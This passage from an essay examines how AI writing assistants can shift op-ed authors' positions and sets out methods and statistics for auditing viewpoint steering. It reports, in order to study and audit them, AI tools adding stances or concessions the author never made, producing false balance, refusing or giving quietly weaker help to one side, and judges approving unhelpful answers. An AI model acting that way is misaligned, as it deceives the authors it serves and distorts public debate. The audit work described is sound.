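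The best defence of the *Journal* is that its critics already accept ghostwriting by people. Kennedy quotes Richard Tofel, who writes a newsletter about journalism, comparing AI-written op-eds to ghostwritten ones. A busy executive who approves an aide's draft has done no more writing than Druckenmiller did, and readers rarely learn about the aide. Kennedy instead concludes that op-eds should be original or fully disclose who did the work. That is more consistent than banning AI while printing ghostwritten columns. But disclosure still wouldn't show readers whether a ghostwriter or an AI had changed the author's position.

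### Why the bans are hard to enforce

Editors can't reliably tell who has broken these rules. Megan Schrader of the *Denver Post* told Nieman Lab that the paper screens columns with a detector from Grammarly, which also sells AI writing tools. She is still certain the paper has unknowingly published AI-written pieces. Jung has tested detectors and doesn't find them especially reliable.

Detectors give a rough idea of how common AI text is. For Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, reporters ran a month of guest pieces from three leading publications through the detector Pangram. It labelled 10 of the 310 pieces as at least 80 per cent AI and another 40 as partly AI. When New York Focus, a local news site, checked 43 recent op-eds by New York politicians, Pangram flagged most of them as containing at least some AI text. Politicians often have staff write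 for them, so an aide may have used the AI.

None of this would help an editor enforce a rule about changes to an author's position. A flag shows that a passage resembles AI writing, but not whether the AI polished the text faithfully or added a trial period.

### The *Los Angeles Times* labels

In March 2025 the *Los Angeles Times* launched Insights, an AI tool that placed finished opinion pieces on a scale from left to right, summarised their arguments and added opposing views with links. The owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, wanted readers to see more than one side.

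The tool's task was to find another side, and within a day or so it produced an obvious and public case of false balance. Below a column about the Ku Klux Klan's history in Anaheim, California, it added that some local accounts had presented the Klan as a response to social change rather than as a movement driven by hate. The newspaper removed the feature from that column.

Benton (2025), in *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, objects to the labels even when they are accurate, arguing that they make columns less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind". Suppose a conservative driver reads the column on free buses because it promises emptier roads. If the page labels it "Left", agreeing means siding with the other camp, and the driver may stop reading. Even if readers deserve to know where a writer stands, the column already makes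 that clear, and the label adds a judgement about which political group the position belongs to.

The tool didn't change authors' words, so it caused no stance drift, but it raised objections that authors had no chance to answer. An assistant that sent the same objections to the author before publication could have improved the column, and an editor could have discarded the objection about the Klan.

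The newspaper had lost much of the staff who might have done this work. Euronews (2025) reports that three of the newspaper's six editorial writers resigned after Soon-Shiong blocked an endorsement of Kamala Harris, and that the other three had left by the end of March 2025.

### Government contracts in the United States

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that, according to Briefly, barred "woke" AI from federal contracts. Under the order, agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put these requirements into their contracts and to ask suppliers for documents about how their models work.

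The order covers government purchases, so it doesn't apply to a resident using a commercial assistant or a newspaper choosing a writing coach. It would apply to a federal press officer who used a government-bought assistant to edit an agency head's op-ed. Even then, the assistant could polish a one-sided piece, because the partisan judgement would come from the user. As with OpenAI's rules, the ban covers only intentional bias, so a model whose edits unintentionally favoured one side would not obviously break it.

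### The gap in European law

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that European law doesn't yet cover this kind of influence either. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, but it is unclear whether this includes testing whether a model nudges opinions in one direction, or disclosing the result. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", but the Act's examples, such as illegal, false or discriminatory content, don't include an edit that makes a column slightly more favourable to gun control.

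The Act has stricter rules for systems "intended to be used" to influence elections or voting. General writing assistants don't have that purpose. Tsirtsis and colleagues think the rules could apply if research established that such tools affect votes, but that seems doubtful, because proof of an effect wouldn't show that anyone intended it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed these rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

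Labelling rules won't fill the gap. The Act requires publishers to disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, but it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Most newspaper columns would qualify for this exemption. And a label would show only that AI was involved, not what it had changed.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to civic discourse and elections, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that the Act falls short, and the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* makes the same point about both laws. Even read generously, these duties would cover only editing tools built into very large platforms, not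 an assistant in a word processor.

### Should neutrality be a legal requirement?

The case for a legal requirement rests on how many people use the same few models. Authors mostly can't see a slant in the help they get, and voluntary rules offer limited protection because companies can rewrite them at any time. OpenAI, for example, updated its Spec twice between August and October 2026. A government that buys a product can also reasonably specify what it wants, like any other customer.

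*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that neutrality can be defined well enough to use. The paper rejects several definitions. It rejects having no effect on people's beliefs, because a model trained for that would lie to stop people from changing their minds. It also rejects accuracy alone, because someone can mislead people with true facts. It settles on the equal-approval standard discussed earlier, in which people on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective.

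The strongest argument against a mandate is that somebody has to decide what neutral means, and a government has more to gain from the answer than almost anyone. Opponents can make this argument even if they think assistants are unfair. The American order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, and a later administration could keep the rest of the wording and name a different dogma. OpenAI has a similar worry about itself. It writes that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

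A mandate that went beyond government purchases would also face legal trouble in the United States. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. A law specifying how even-handed a newspaper's AI editing assistant must be would probably meet the same objection, since it would interfere with the paper's editing.

Both sides of this dispute focus mostly on a requirement that is wrong for editing. Stray's definition would require defenders of fares to agree that the resident's column fairly includes their perspective, but a column that satisfied them would no longer express the resident's view. It would be better to require assistants to preserve authors' positions equally well, whichever side the authors take. A regulator could ask for this without deciding which position on buses is neutral, because each edit would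 be judged against the author's own draft.

This would work less well for criticism, where no draft can serve as the standard. To enforce equal treatment there, an official would have to decide whether quoting a campaign group's poll is a flaw, then apply the same decision to the other side's polls. Newspapers and developers can make such judgements and let authors who disagree go elsewhere, but a government that made them for everyone would be taking part in the argument.

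## Working methods that keep the position with the author

Authors can decide when an assistant sees their work and what form its help takes, without waiting for better rules. Researchers have run experiments on two of the methods below, writing before consulting an AI and getting AI feedback as comments. The case for the others rests mostly on human editing and on studies of what goes wrong when authors don't use them.

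### The thesis, written down first

The resident who wants free buses could write a short note before opening the assistant: "The council should scrap bus fares next year. I'm sure about scrapping them but less sure about the date. A trial would be a poor substitute." This takes about a minute. The note records what the resident thinks and how strongly, and to write it the resident has to decide about a trial before the assistant proposes one.

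In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list reasons for a claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of illness. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the others had to enter three ideas of their own first. Those who started alone produced more ideas and felt more ownership of the result. Their ideas also overlapped less with the model's, though some of this was inevitable because they wrote three before seeing any of the model's. They took longer, averaging 711 seconds compared with 575. The researchers supplied the claim, so the experiment can't show whether starting alone protects a person's own view.

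Starting alone can also backfire when time is short. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 393 people read seven documents about a company's proposal for dealing with contaminated water, then wrote an essay recommending a decision. Each participant had a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments and careful use of sources, and lost points for errors.

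| When people had the chatbot | Score with 10 minutes | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

Among people given ten minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. Those given thirty minutes did better when they got it late, although no difference between any two of these groups was statistically significant. A columnist on a tight deadline may still have time to start alone. The people in the study had to read seven unfamiliar documents, while a columnist usually knows the subject and needs only a minute to write a thesis.

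When they had thirty minutes, people who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. That counts as an improvement in a test of critical thinking. In a column, it could mean that the author had answered the objections or had made a milder case. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's position had changed.

Writing down a thesis may make an author reluctant to abandon it, so the author should be free to change it at any point, as long as they do it on purpose.

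A developer could also delay the suggestions. Bhat and colleagues propose that assistants complete sentences at the cursor only when the writer's direction is clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or stance would appear less often, in a sidebar, with a preview of how each option would alter the surrounding text. They have not tested this design. It requires software that can tell which suggestions might change the stance. A written thesis would at least give the software something to compare the suggestions with.

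### Questions about ambiguous sentences

Suppose the draft includes the sentence "The council shouldn't scrap fares just for pensioners." The author may want free buses for everybody, or may think pensioners should pay like everyone else. An assistant that guessed wrong would reverse the column's position. Here the column's thesis makes clear which the author means, so the assistant doesn't need to ask.

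An editing assistant needs to ask about "Fares should go once the new depot opens", which could set a condition or just give a date. A good question would be, "Does the depot have to open first, are you only saying when, or do you mean something else?"

An assistant's questions can also steer an author. *Tutoring Style, Tutoring Strategy*, a history of how universities tutor writing, describes two tutors who worked with the same student, Joe. The schoolteacher began with closed or leading questions and controlled the rest of the session. The first-year student asked how Joe felt about the paper and where he wanted to take it, and they talked more like equals. Carol Severino, who analysed the transcripts, found it hard to say which session was better. Two sessions prove little, but a question like "Wouldn't a gradual cut be more realistic?" could easily push the resident towards a different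 policy.

Human editors' use of queries supports having the assistant ask the author what a sentence means. Like queries, these questions take up the author's time, so the assistant should ask only when the sentence's possible meanings would give the column different positions.

### Edits the author can refuse one at a time

If the assistant leaves the draft intact and shows each change beside it, the author can decide on each one separately, such as accepting a new comma but rejecting a new verb, instead of judging a rewritten paragraph as a whole.

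The author's wording should also stay unless the author acts to change it. One of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that suggestions were "more like a default". Another accepted "overall, social media is good for society" and then deleted "overall", because he wasn't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. That left the claim that social media is good for society. Writers can evidently correct a suggested sentence without deciding whether they want it at all.

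Some indirect evidence supports keeping edits small. Annotators who labelled student revisions agreed more often about phrases than about whole sentences, though that doesn't show that authors who see small edits keep their positions better. Reviewing forty small edits at ten seconds each would take nearly seven minutes, and a bored author may start accepting them unread. The assistant can reduce the number of decisions by grouping spelling corrections under one button. It also has to group edits that depend on one another, such as splitting a sentence and giving the second half a new subject, and these groups are harder to judge than a single change.

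### A plain note beside substantive edits

An author can see an edit and still miss that it changes their claim. If the assistant suggests replacing "will" with "could", it might add the note, "This turns your prediction into a possibility." A note such as "Improved flow" would be worse than no note because it would hide the change in meaning.

General warnings that AI distorts opinions did not change which paragraphs authors approved. A note beside the edit may work better because it points to the words that need a decision, but this is plausible, not established.

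It also depends on the assistant recognising what its edit has changed. If it misses a change in meaning, the author may assume the edit is safe because there is no note. As a simpler check that needs no judgement from the model, the software could mark every edit that adds or removes a number, a "not", a "because" or a common hedge. This would flag some harmless edits, such as cutting "possibly" from "may possibly". It would also miss a change from "kill" to "reduce", so the author would still have to see every change.

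### Criticism without replacement prose

When an assistant rewrites a weak argument, it not only identifies the problem but also chooses how to fix it. It could instead describe the problem and let the author fix it. University writing centres in the United States, where students bring drafts to a tutor, have debated this kind of restraint for more than thirty years.

Writing centres began around the 1940s as "labs" or "clinics" that corrected students' papers, and in the 1970s and 1980s many turned towards helping students write for themselves. Jeff Brooks named this approach in his 1991 essay "Minimalist Tutoring". Sexton (2015), in *Minimalist Tutoring…Online?*, summarises its goal as producing better writers, not excellent papers, so a tutor who fixes a paper has become an editor. Tutors in this tradition ask open questions and don't write on the student's paper. If a student wouldn't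 engage, Brooks even advised the tutor to disengage too.

Shamoon and Burns (1995), in *A Critique of Pure Tutoring*, objected to minimalist tutoring, arguing that art and music students learn well from a master who demonstrates and tells them what to do. *Tutoring Style, Tutoring Strategy* also covers other critics, who thought minimalism could be unfair. Nancy Grimm argued that minimalist tutors withhold what insiders know and leave students from other backgrounds to guess what the university expects. One student rated the prominent writing-centre scholar Muriel Harris "not very effective" because Harris "just sat there while I had to find my own answers".

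In 2015, Brooks wrote in WLN, the newsletter that had first published the essay, that he had offered "no research—just experiential advice" after less than three years as a tutor. The tutors who responded were divided. Timothy Conklin had watched a student repeatedly ask a tutor to craft her argument for her. The tutor replied that she didn't know which argument to choose, because it wasn't her paper, and the student left with better writing and more confidence. Owain Heyden, who mostly tutored people writing in a second language, felt that a tutor who answers "What do you think?" when asked where a sentence should go is only "playing a role".

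Brooks's concern for ownership applies to columnists, but his main reason doesn't apply to most of them, since they want a good column on deadline and haven't asked for lessons. Peter Carino, who also took part in the dispute, suggested that tutors should direct less when the student knows more. Columnists know better than anyone what they believe, but they may know little about council budgets or how to open a column. So an assistant can be blunt about a wrong figure or an opening buried too far down, but should ask questions about what the author wants to claim.

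Recent studies suggest that comments from an AI can help people revise. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants, in which students revised their essays better when the teaching assistants could adopt or edit AI-suggested comments than when they wrote all the comments unaided. But teachers had refined detailed marking criteria for the AI and the teaching assistants to follow, and a column on free buses has no such criteria. In the email experiment by Naveed and Fain, people improved their drafts by around 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5 after about three exchanges with an assistant per email.

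In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe Writor, a tool they built on writing-centre principles. It comments on a draft but gives the writer no text to copy. Thirty instructors, tutors and AI researchers judged its feedback at least as good as a commercial chatbot's, and the educators most sceptical of AI liked it best. But experts' approval doesn't show what writers would do with the feedback, and none of these studies measured whether comments preserve an author's position better than replacement text does. Comments also make more work for the author, who has to write every revision.

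### When the tutor disagrees with the paper

Writing centres have also had to decide how tutors should treat opinions they dislike. The University of Texas at Austin's writing centre tells its consultants to act as outside readers, not authorities, and leaves all final decisions to the writer (UWC, 2025). Praxis' *Writing Centers and the Rhetoric of Toleration* adds that changing a writer's mind isn't a consultant's job, and that consultants who feel unsafe may hand the session to a colleague.

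In *Tutoring Controversial Topics in the Writing Center*, Slowik recalls a student who brought a paper arguing that transgender people should not serve in the military. Slowik disagreed, panicked and spent most of the session on grammar and citations. This avoided a quarrel, but the student got little help with the argument because of the side it took. An AI assistant could also give one side less help with its arguments while remaining polite, and counting hostile comments would not reveal it.

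*What to Do When a Writer Has a Controversial Stance*, a post on the Chicago-area writing tutors' blog UCWbLing, recommends separating the writer from the paper and returning to the fundamentals of argument. For offensive wording, another UCWbLing post, *Taking Tutoring Personal*, suggests warning the writer that a statement "might come off as racist to the reader" instead of accusing them of racism. This warning is useful if readers would react that way, but evasive if the tutor is describing only their own reaction.

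Slowik now recommends questions that improve the writing whatever the tutor thinks, but wants tutors to "push back hard" against hate speech. Any assistant will have a limit like this, and where it lies affects which authors get full help. If an assistant won't work on a passage, it should refuse openly so that the author can go elsewhere. An author who gets deliberately weak help may mistake it for the best available.

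### One disputed sentence

Suppose the resident's column now says, "Drivers will leave their cars at home." The resident has asked for a full review, and the assistant leaves the sentence unchanged and comments, "Do you mean most drivers, or enough to affect traffic? Either way, a transport planner will ask how you know."

"Enough to make a difference," the resident replies. "And don't water it down. I'm sick of columns that say 'might'."

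"You can keep 'will'," the assistant answers, "but the prediction lacks evidence. I'd also ask for a source if a column defending fares predicted that the new passengers would be people who used to walk. You could look for a town that has tried free buses, or base your argument on the passengers you already have, which doesn't need this forecast."

The resident finds a report from a similar town where some drivers switched, and writes, "Some drivers will leave their cars at home, as they did in the last town to try this." The assistant notes that "some" narrows the claim but leaves the call to scrap fares unchanged. It asks whether the resident wants to name the town. The resident names it and keeps "some".

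The resident weakened the claim after looking at evidence, and wrote the new wording. If the assistant had changed "will" to "may" in the first minute, the resident would have had a less certain claim without the example. The exchange took longer, mostly because of the time spent finding the report, so an author wouldn't want one for every sentence.

### Comparing the finished column with the thesis

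Edits that are each acceptable can together change the author's position. Before publication, someone who hasn't seen the author's original note of the thesis can read the column and write down what the author wants and how firmly. The author then compares the two. If the note was a firm demand and the reader writes "wants the council to look into cheaper buses", the edits have weakened the position, even if the author approved every one.

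A friend can do this check in five minutes. A model in a fresh session is quicker, but models have mistaken mild opinions for strong ones, so it could wrongly flag a cautious column or miss one that had become too forceful. The reranking experiment suggests that comparing a text with a target can help on average, but one friend's verdict on a single column is much less certain, so asking two friends would be better.

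A column that doesn't match the note may still be right, since the author may have changed their mind for good reasons while writing. In that case the author updates the note, and the assistant shouldn't edit the column back to the earlier opinion.

### Authors who let AI write most of the text

Authors who write everything with AI, as Stanley Druckenmiller does, may find these methods fussy. The best argument for working that way is that an author contributes a judgement and takes responsibility for it, and producing sentences is a separate skill. Without AI, someone with a good argument but poor English could be shut out of public debate, which is close to Heyden's complaint about minimalism. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) cites research in which writers made a similar distinction. When content mattered most, they tended to resist AI while planning but welcomed its help putting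 ideas into words.

These methods allow an author to have a model write most of the text, because they limit changes to the author's position, not the share of machine-written words. But an author who doesn't write a draft loses one of the protections, because there are no original sentences to compare with the model's. The risk is also higher, since models distort readers' impressions more when they have less of the author's own text.

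Their thesis note therefore needs to be fuller and include the reasons they would give, what they would concede and what they would refuse to endorse. If the resident's jottings for the free-bus column had included "no trial", the resident could have checked the AI's draft against them and found the one-year trial in its last sentence.

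## How to audit an assistant for viewpoint steering

An author can compare a finished column with an earlier note to see whether an assistant changed the column, but testing whether the assistant treats opposing authors alike takes several hundred drafts from both sides. A newspaper, a university or a group of volunteers could run this audit with only ordinary user accounts and some patient readers.

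### Questions and drafts

The auditor chooses about ten contested questions and phrases each as a proposition. The political left should favour about half of the propositions and the right the other half. If the left favoured all of them, an assistant that makes every column warmer towards its subject would look left-wing. Suppose the edits move columns by 0.03 towards "in favour" on both halves, on the scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The political shifts cancel, so the assistant leans towards agreement but not towards the left. The auditor also includes a few local questions, such as bus fares, to see what happens when party loyalty gives little guidance.

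For each question, the auditor collects unpublished drafts from people who hold the view they argue for. Published columns are easier to find, but an editor has already worked on them and the model may have seen them in training. Each draft should come from a different author, since drafts by the same person share that person's habits.

The two sides' drafts also need to be about equally good, because an assistant with no political lean could change the weaker side's drafts more. In a study by Röttger and colleagues of how readers see AI-assisted writers, AI help made writers seem 18.3 points more confident if their own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for confidence, but only 2.6 points more confident if they were at the 90th. Readers from both camps should rate the drafts for quality, because supporters may be generous to their own side. Before the assistant sees any drafts, the auditor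 matches them on quality, length, strength of opinion and number of grammatical mistakes.

Auditors can use mirrored pairs of drafts to test whether an assistant criticizes opposing views equally. For example, one draft says that seven in ten residents want free buses, the other says that seven in ten want to keep fares, and each cites a poll on its own campaign's website. The auditor also needs versions of both drafts without the poll, to measure how often the assistant objects when nothing is wrong. Setting the drafts in an invented town prevents the assistant from discovering that one side's figure is true.

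The audit needs real drafts as well as mirrored pairs. An assistant might treat the pairs identically but shift one side's real drafts more, perhaps because that side uses more sarcasm. Comparing the two results would help the developer see where to look for the cause, but authors on that side would still get worse help.

### Running the tasks and scoring the results

The auditor gives the assistant four tasks for each real draft, each in a separate session: correct only the grammar, polish the draft, rewrite it for clarity, and criticise it. The mirrored drafts need only the criticism task. The auditor words each request in advance, preferably in two or three versions, and turns off any memory of earlier chats. Because assistants give more favourable feedback on work the user claims to have written, the auditor should introduce every draft in the same way or not at all. The auditor saves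 every output with the date, product, model name and settings.

An audit should record refusals separately from edits. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine models to improve tweets, gpt-oss-20b refused 8.9 per cent of the time and the other eight less than 2 per cent. The researchers left refusals out, which makes sense when measuring edits. But if an assistant refuses one side's drafts more often, an auditor who discards the refusals will miss some of the worst treatment of that side.

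A classifier or a language model can then give each text an opinion score, without information about which version is the original. The auditor subtracts one score from the other, which cancels any error common to both, such as rating every text about buses 0.05 too favourably. Subtraction does not cancel errors caused by the editing itself. If the scorer rates fluent prose as more favourable, the audit will show a shift even when the edit preserved the author's opinion.

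To help detect this, several professional editors with a mix of political views should carry out the three editing tasks on a random sample of the drafts, under the same instructions as the assistant. If their polished versions also score 0.02 higher than the originals, either the editors lean the same way or the scorer is responding to polish. None of the published tests described below includes professional editors, so nobody knows how much drift is normal for human editors. Their drift is a baseline, not a target, because an assistant could match it and still move columns too far.

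Blind readers can show whether the scorer is right. Half should support the proposition and half oppose it, and each should see only one version of a column, without learning whether AI had edited it. Each reader then says what the author wants and how firmly. One reader's answer is not very reliable. If agreement about stance is as weak as agreement about certainty was in the study by Belem and colleagues (about 0.25), averaging nine readers' answers would raise the reliability to about 0.75, which is good enough to check a scorer. If the two groups see shifts of different sizes, the auditor should report both. If they disagree about the direction, the audit has no result on that question.

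Two people with opposing views decide whether each critique identifies the planted flaw. They need a rule beforehand for what counts. For example, "this poll reached mostly supporters" counts, but "consider adding more sources" doesn't.

### Three measures

Let x be a draft's opinion score before editing and y its score afterwards. The audit should report three things:

- **Average signed drift:** the average of y − x, giving each side equal weight. A positive figure means movement towards "in favour".
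- **Change in strength on each side:** the average of y − x for authors in favour, and the average of x − y for authors against. A negative figure means that the assistant weakened that side's columns.
- **Flag gap:** the percentage of flawed drafts in favour that the assistant flags, minus the percentage for their mirrored drafts against. Under equal standards it is zero.

Here is how five imaginary assistants would score on free buses.

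| Assistant | Strength, for | Strength, against | Signed drift | Flag gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful editor, even critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pulls both sides to the middle | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushes every column towards free buses | +0.04 | −0.04 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Softens only the columns against | 0 | −0.08 | +0.04 | 0 |
| Faithful editor, uneven critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 points |

The second assistant's two pulls are equal and opposite, so the signed drift is zero although every author has lost part of the argument.

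Signed drift also can't distinguish the third assistant from the fourth. Both score +0.04, but one changes everybody's columns and the other changes only those of people who defend fares. Signed drift is half the difference between the two changes in strength, so readers can calculate it from those changes. It is still worth reporting because it shows how far the average column moves when many authors use the same assistant.

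The last assistant would pass any test of its edits, but it flags 60 per cent of the bad polls in columns for free buses and 80 per cent of those in columns against them. This difference shows up only in the flag gap. The auditor should calculate the same gap for the versions without the poll, since an assistant can also be unfair by objecting to sound arguments.

Averages can hide a few large changes. If one column in fifty goes from 0.8 to 0.2 and the rest don't change, the average change in strength is only −0.012. Liu and colleagues, who tested whether models preserve an assigned stance, sort every change into one of five patterns: mild positions becoming strong, strong ones becoming mild, positions becoming neutral, neutral texts gaining a stance, and complete reversals. An auditor whose readers use the same five labels, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", can count how often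 each pattern occurs and publish the counts beside the averages.

### How many drafts it takes

The number of drafts depends on the smallest drift worth detecting and on how much the changes vary from one draft to the next. For the usual standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drift, the formula is

number of drafts = ((1.96 + 0.84) × standard deviation / drift)²

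The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. Suppose the auditor wants to detect an average drift of 0.02, and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.15, so about two thirds of them fall within 0.15 of the average. Then

(2.80 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 21² = 441

or about 220 drafts on each side. The standard deviation makes a large difference. At 0.10 the audit would need 196 drafts, and at 0.25 it would need 1,225, so a pilot with fifty drafts is worth the trouble.

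It is harder to find out whether the assistant changes the strength of one side's columns more than the other's, because the auditor has to estimate two averages and both are uncertain. Detecting a gap of 0.02 takes twice as many drafts on each side, 2 × 441 = 882, or 1,764 in total. The formula for signed drift gives the same total, because a gap of 0.02 in strength is a signed drift of 0.01, and halving the drift to be detected quadruples the number of drafts.

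These sample sizes are numbers of different drafts. Running 88 drafts through the assistant five times each produces 440 outputs but much less information than running 440 different drafts once each, because the assistant tends to change the same draft in similar ways each time. If the changes to the same draft correlate at 0.6 across runs, running each draft five times reduces the number of drafts needed from 441 to about 300.

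Suppose the assistant catches a flaw 80 per cent of the time on one side and 70 per cent on the other. With unrelated drafts, the auditor would need about 290 flawed ones per side to detect this flag gap. Mirrored pairs require fewer drafts, because the number needed depends on how often the assistant flags one version and misses the other. If that happens in a fifth of pairs, about 155 pairs are enough.

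A result of "no significant drift" can mean that the assistant is faithful or that the audit was too small, so the auditor should publish the range of drifts that the data allow. With 441 drafts, the 95 per cent range extends 0.014 on either side of the estimate. An audit of that size that found a drift of 0.005 could rule out a drift of 0.02 but not 0.015.

### What the published tests measure

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) built *IssueBench*, the largest public test of political bias in AI writing. They took 3,916 request templates, such as "write a blog about", and 212 political issues from real conversations with chatbots. They worded each issue in neutral, positive and negative ways and paired each wording with every template, which gave 2.49 million prompts. They ran a sample of 636,000 on ten models, eight in November 2024 and two in July 2025, and had another model label the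 stance of each response.

When the prompt was worded neutrally, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its responses on 180 of the 212 issues, and that stance was for or against on 111 of them. The researchers had figures on American voters for 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of those. The voters were volunteers on a polling website, so they may not represent their parties.

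The positive and negative wordings come closest to an author's situation because they give the model a side to argue. GPT-4o-mini usually argued that side but often added points for the other side unasked. It typically did this on 77 issues when told to be positive and on 86 when told to be negative. Because the hedging was nearly equal in both directions, it would barely show in an average signed drift, although it weakens both sides. The researchers also found that the more positively models wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to make them write against it. An author who disagrees with a model's default view may therefore get a weaker column from it.

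*IssueBench* never gives the models a draft, so there is no original to compare the result with. When the researchers sorted the real conversations into issues, they removed a cluster of requests to correct grammar because grammar isn't a political issue. An auditor could reuse their list of issues and replace the templates with editing requests.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political perspectives, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether the two responses are equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

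| Model | Even-handed pairs | Responses acknowledging the other side | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The requests include persuasive essays, stories and jokes, but Anthropic doesn't list editing a user's draft among the task types. For an editing assistant, the middle column should be scored in reverse, because acknowledging the other side may add a concession the author never made. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 was substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. That could help people who ask political questions, but it could also weaken columnists' arguments if it carries over to edits. For its later models Fable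 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported results on bias and integrity similar to those of earlier models.

A high score for even-handedness also wouldn't show that an assistant preserves anyone's position, because an assistant that weakened both sides equally would get a perfect score.

The ranking also depends on the set-up. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without the standing instructions their developers give them in products, while the other models had theirs, and Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the results. Model judges agreed on 92 to 94 per cent of pairs, compared with 85 per cent for people, but judges can agree because they overlook the same things. When Anthropic had GPT-5 judge 250 of the prompts again, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one response, while sounding helpful and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked. An editing assistant could fail in the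 same way if it edited one author's column but sent the other only a polite note about balance.

OpenAI published an evaluation of political bias in October 2025. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model grades the answers for five signs of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the assistant's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and the GPT-5 models did about 30 per cent better than their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

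OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's responses have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is little help in judging the risk to a political column. For an audit, it is more useful to know that even the example answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero for bias. Neither that scale nor an opinion score for edits has a natural zero, so an audit needs human edits for comparison.

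Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked users how slanted they perceived models' answers to be. Ratings by people from both parties can expose a slant that a model judge shares and therefore misses. But to audit an editing assistant, people would have to rate the draft as well, because a reader who sees only the finished column can judge how left-wing it sounds but not whether its author meant it to.

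### The line behind Grok's explanations

None of these tests shows what causes a bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a bias in Grok's "Explain this post" button on X to its cause by running the button's published instructions and then changing them.

The audit used 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life tweets from a 2016 collection, all still online and each from a different account. Grok 4.1 Fast, with web search on, explained each tweet five times, using three bullet points each time, which produced 1,170 claims. GPT-5.4 then labelled each claim as supporting abortion, opposing it or neutral.

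Grok's claims leaned towards the pro-life side. Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95 per cent interval 9 to 38), and 4 points more likely to contradict a pro-choice post than a pro-life one (1 to 8). Both estimates allow for the similarity between claims about the same post.

X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good explanation. The researchers removed one at a time, reran all the posts and compared the results. The lean came from the guideline about "based" insights that challenge mainstream narratives ("based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular opinions). Adding it to the other three increased pro-life claims and reduced both pro-choice and neutral ones. It raised the difference in support by 20 points and the difference in opposition by 5. Two of the other guidelines changed the share of neutral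 claims but didn't account for the lean. The guideline to include only relevant context increased that share, and the one on scientific studies and data reduced it.

The second stage is more convincing than the first. In the first, the pro-life posts may have drawn more support because they differed from the pro-choice ones in other ways, such as making more claims that Grok could back with a source. The second stage changed Grok's guidelines but kept the same posts, so differences between the posts can't explain why removing one line changed the balance.

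The audit does not show that Grok's claims were false, because the judge labelled each claim by the side it helps, and a true claim can count towards the lean. For example, the judge's instructions listed a review's finding that a fetus probably can't feel pain until after the sixth month as support for abortion. The judge's examples were also slightly careless, since one of the five sentences illustrating opposition to abortion appears twice. The researchers used Grok through xAI's programming interface, on ten-year-old posts about one subject. What counts as a mainstream narrative varies by subject, so the same line might push explanations of posts about gun control or vaccines in another direction.

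If the developer published the assistant's instructions, an outsider could audit it by keeping the drafts fixed and removing one instruction at a time. Otherwise, the auditor can vary only the user's request. That may show that "make it more engaging" causes more drift than "polish", but it can't reveal an instruction hidden in the product.

### How an audit can go wrong

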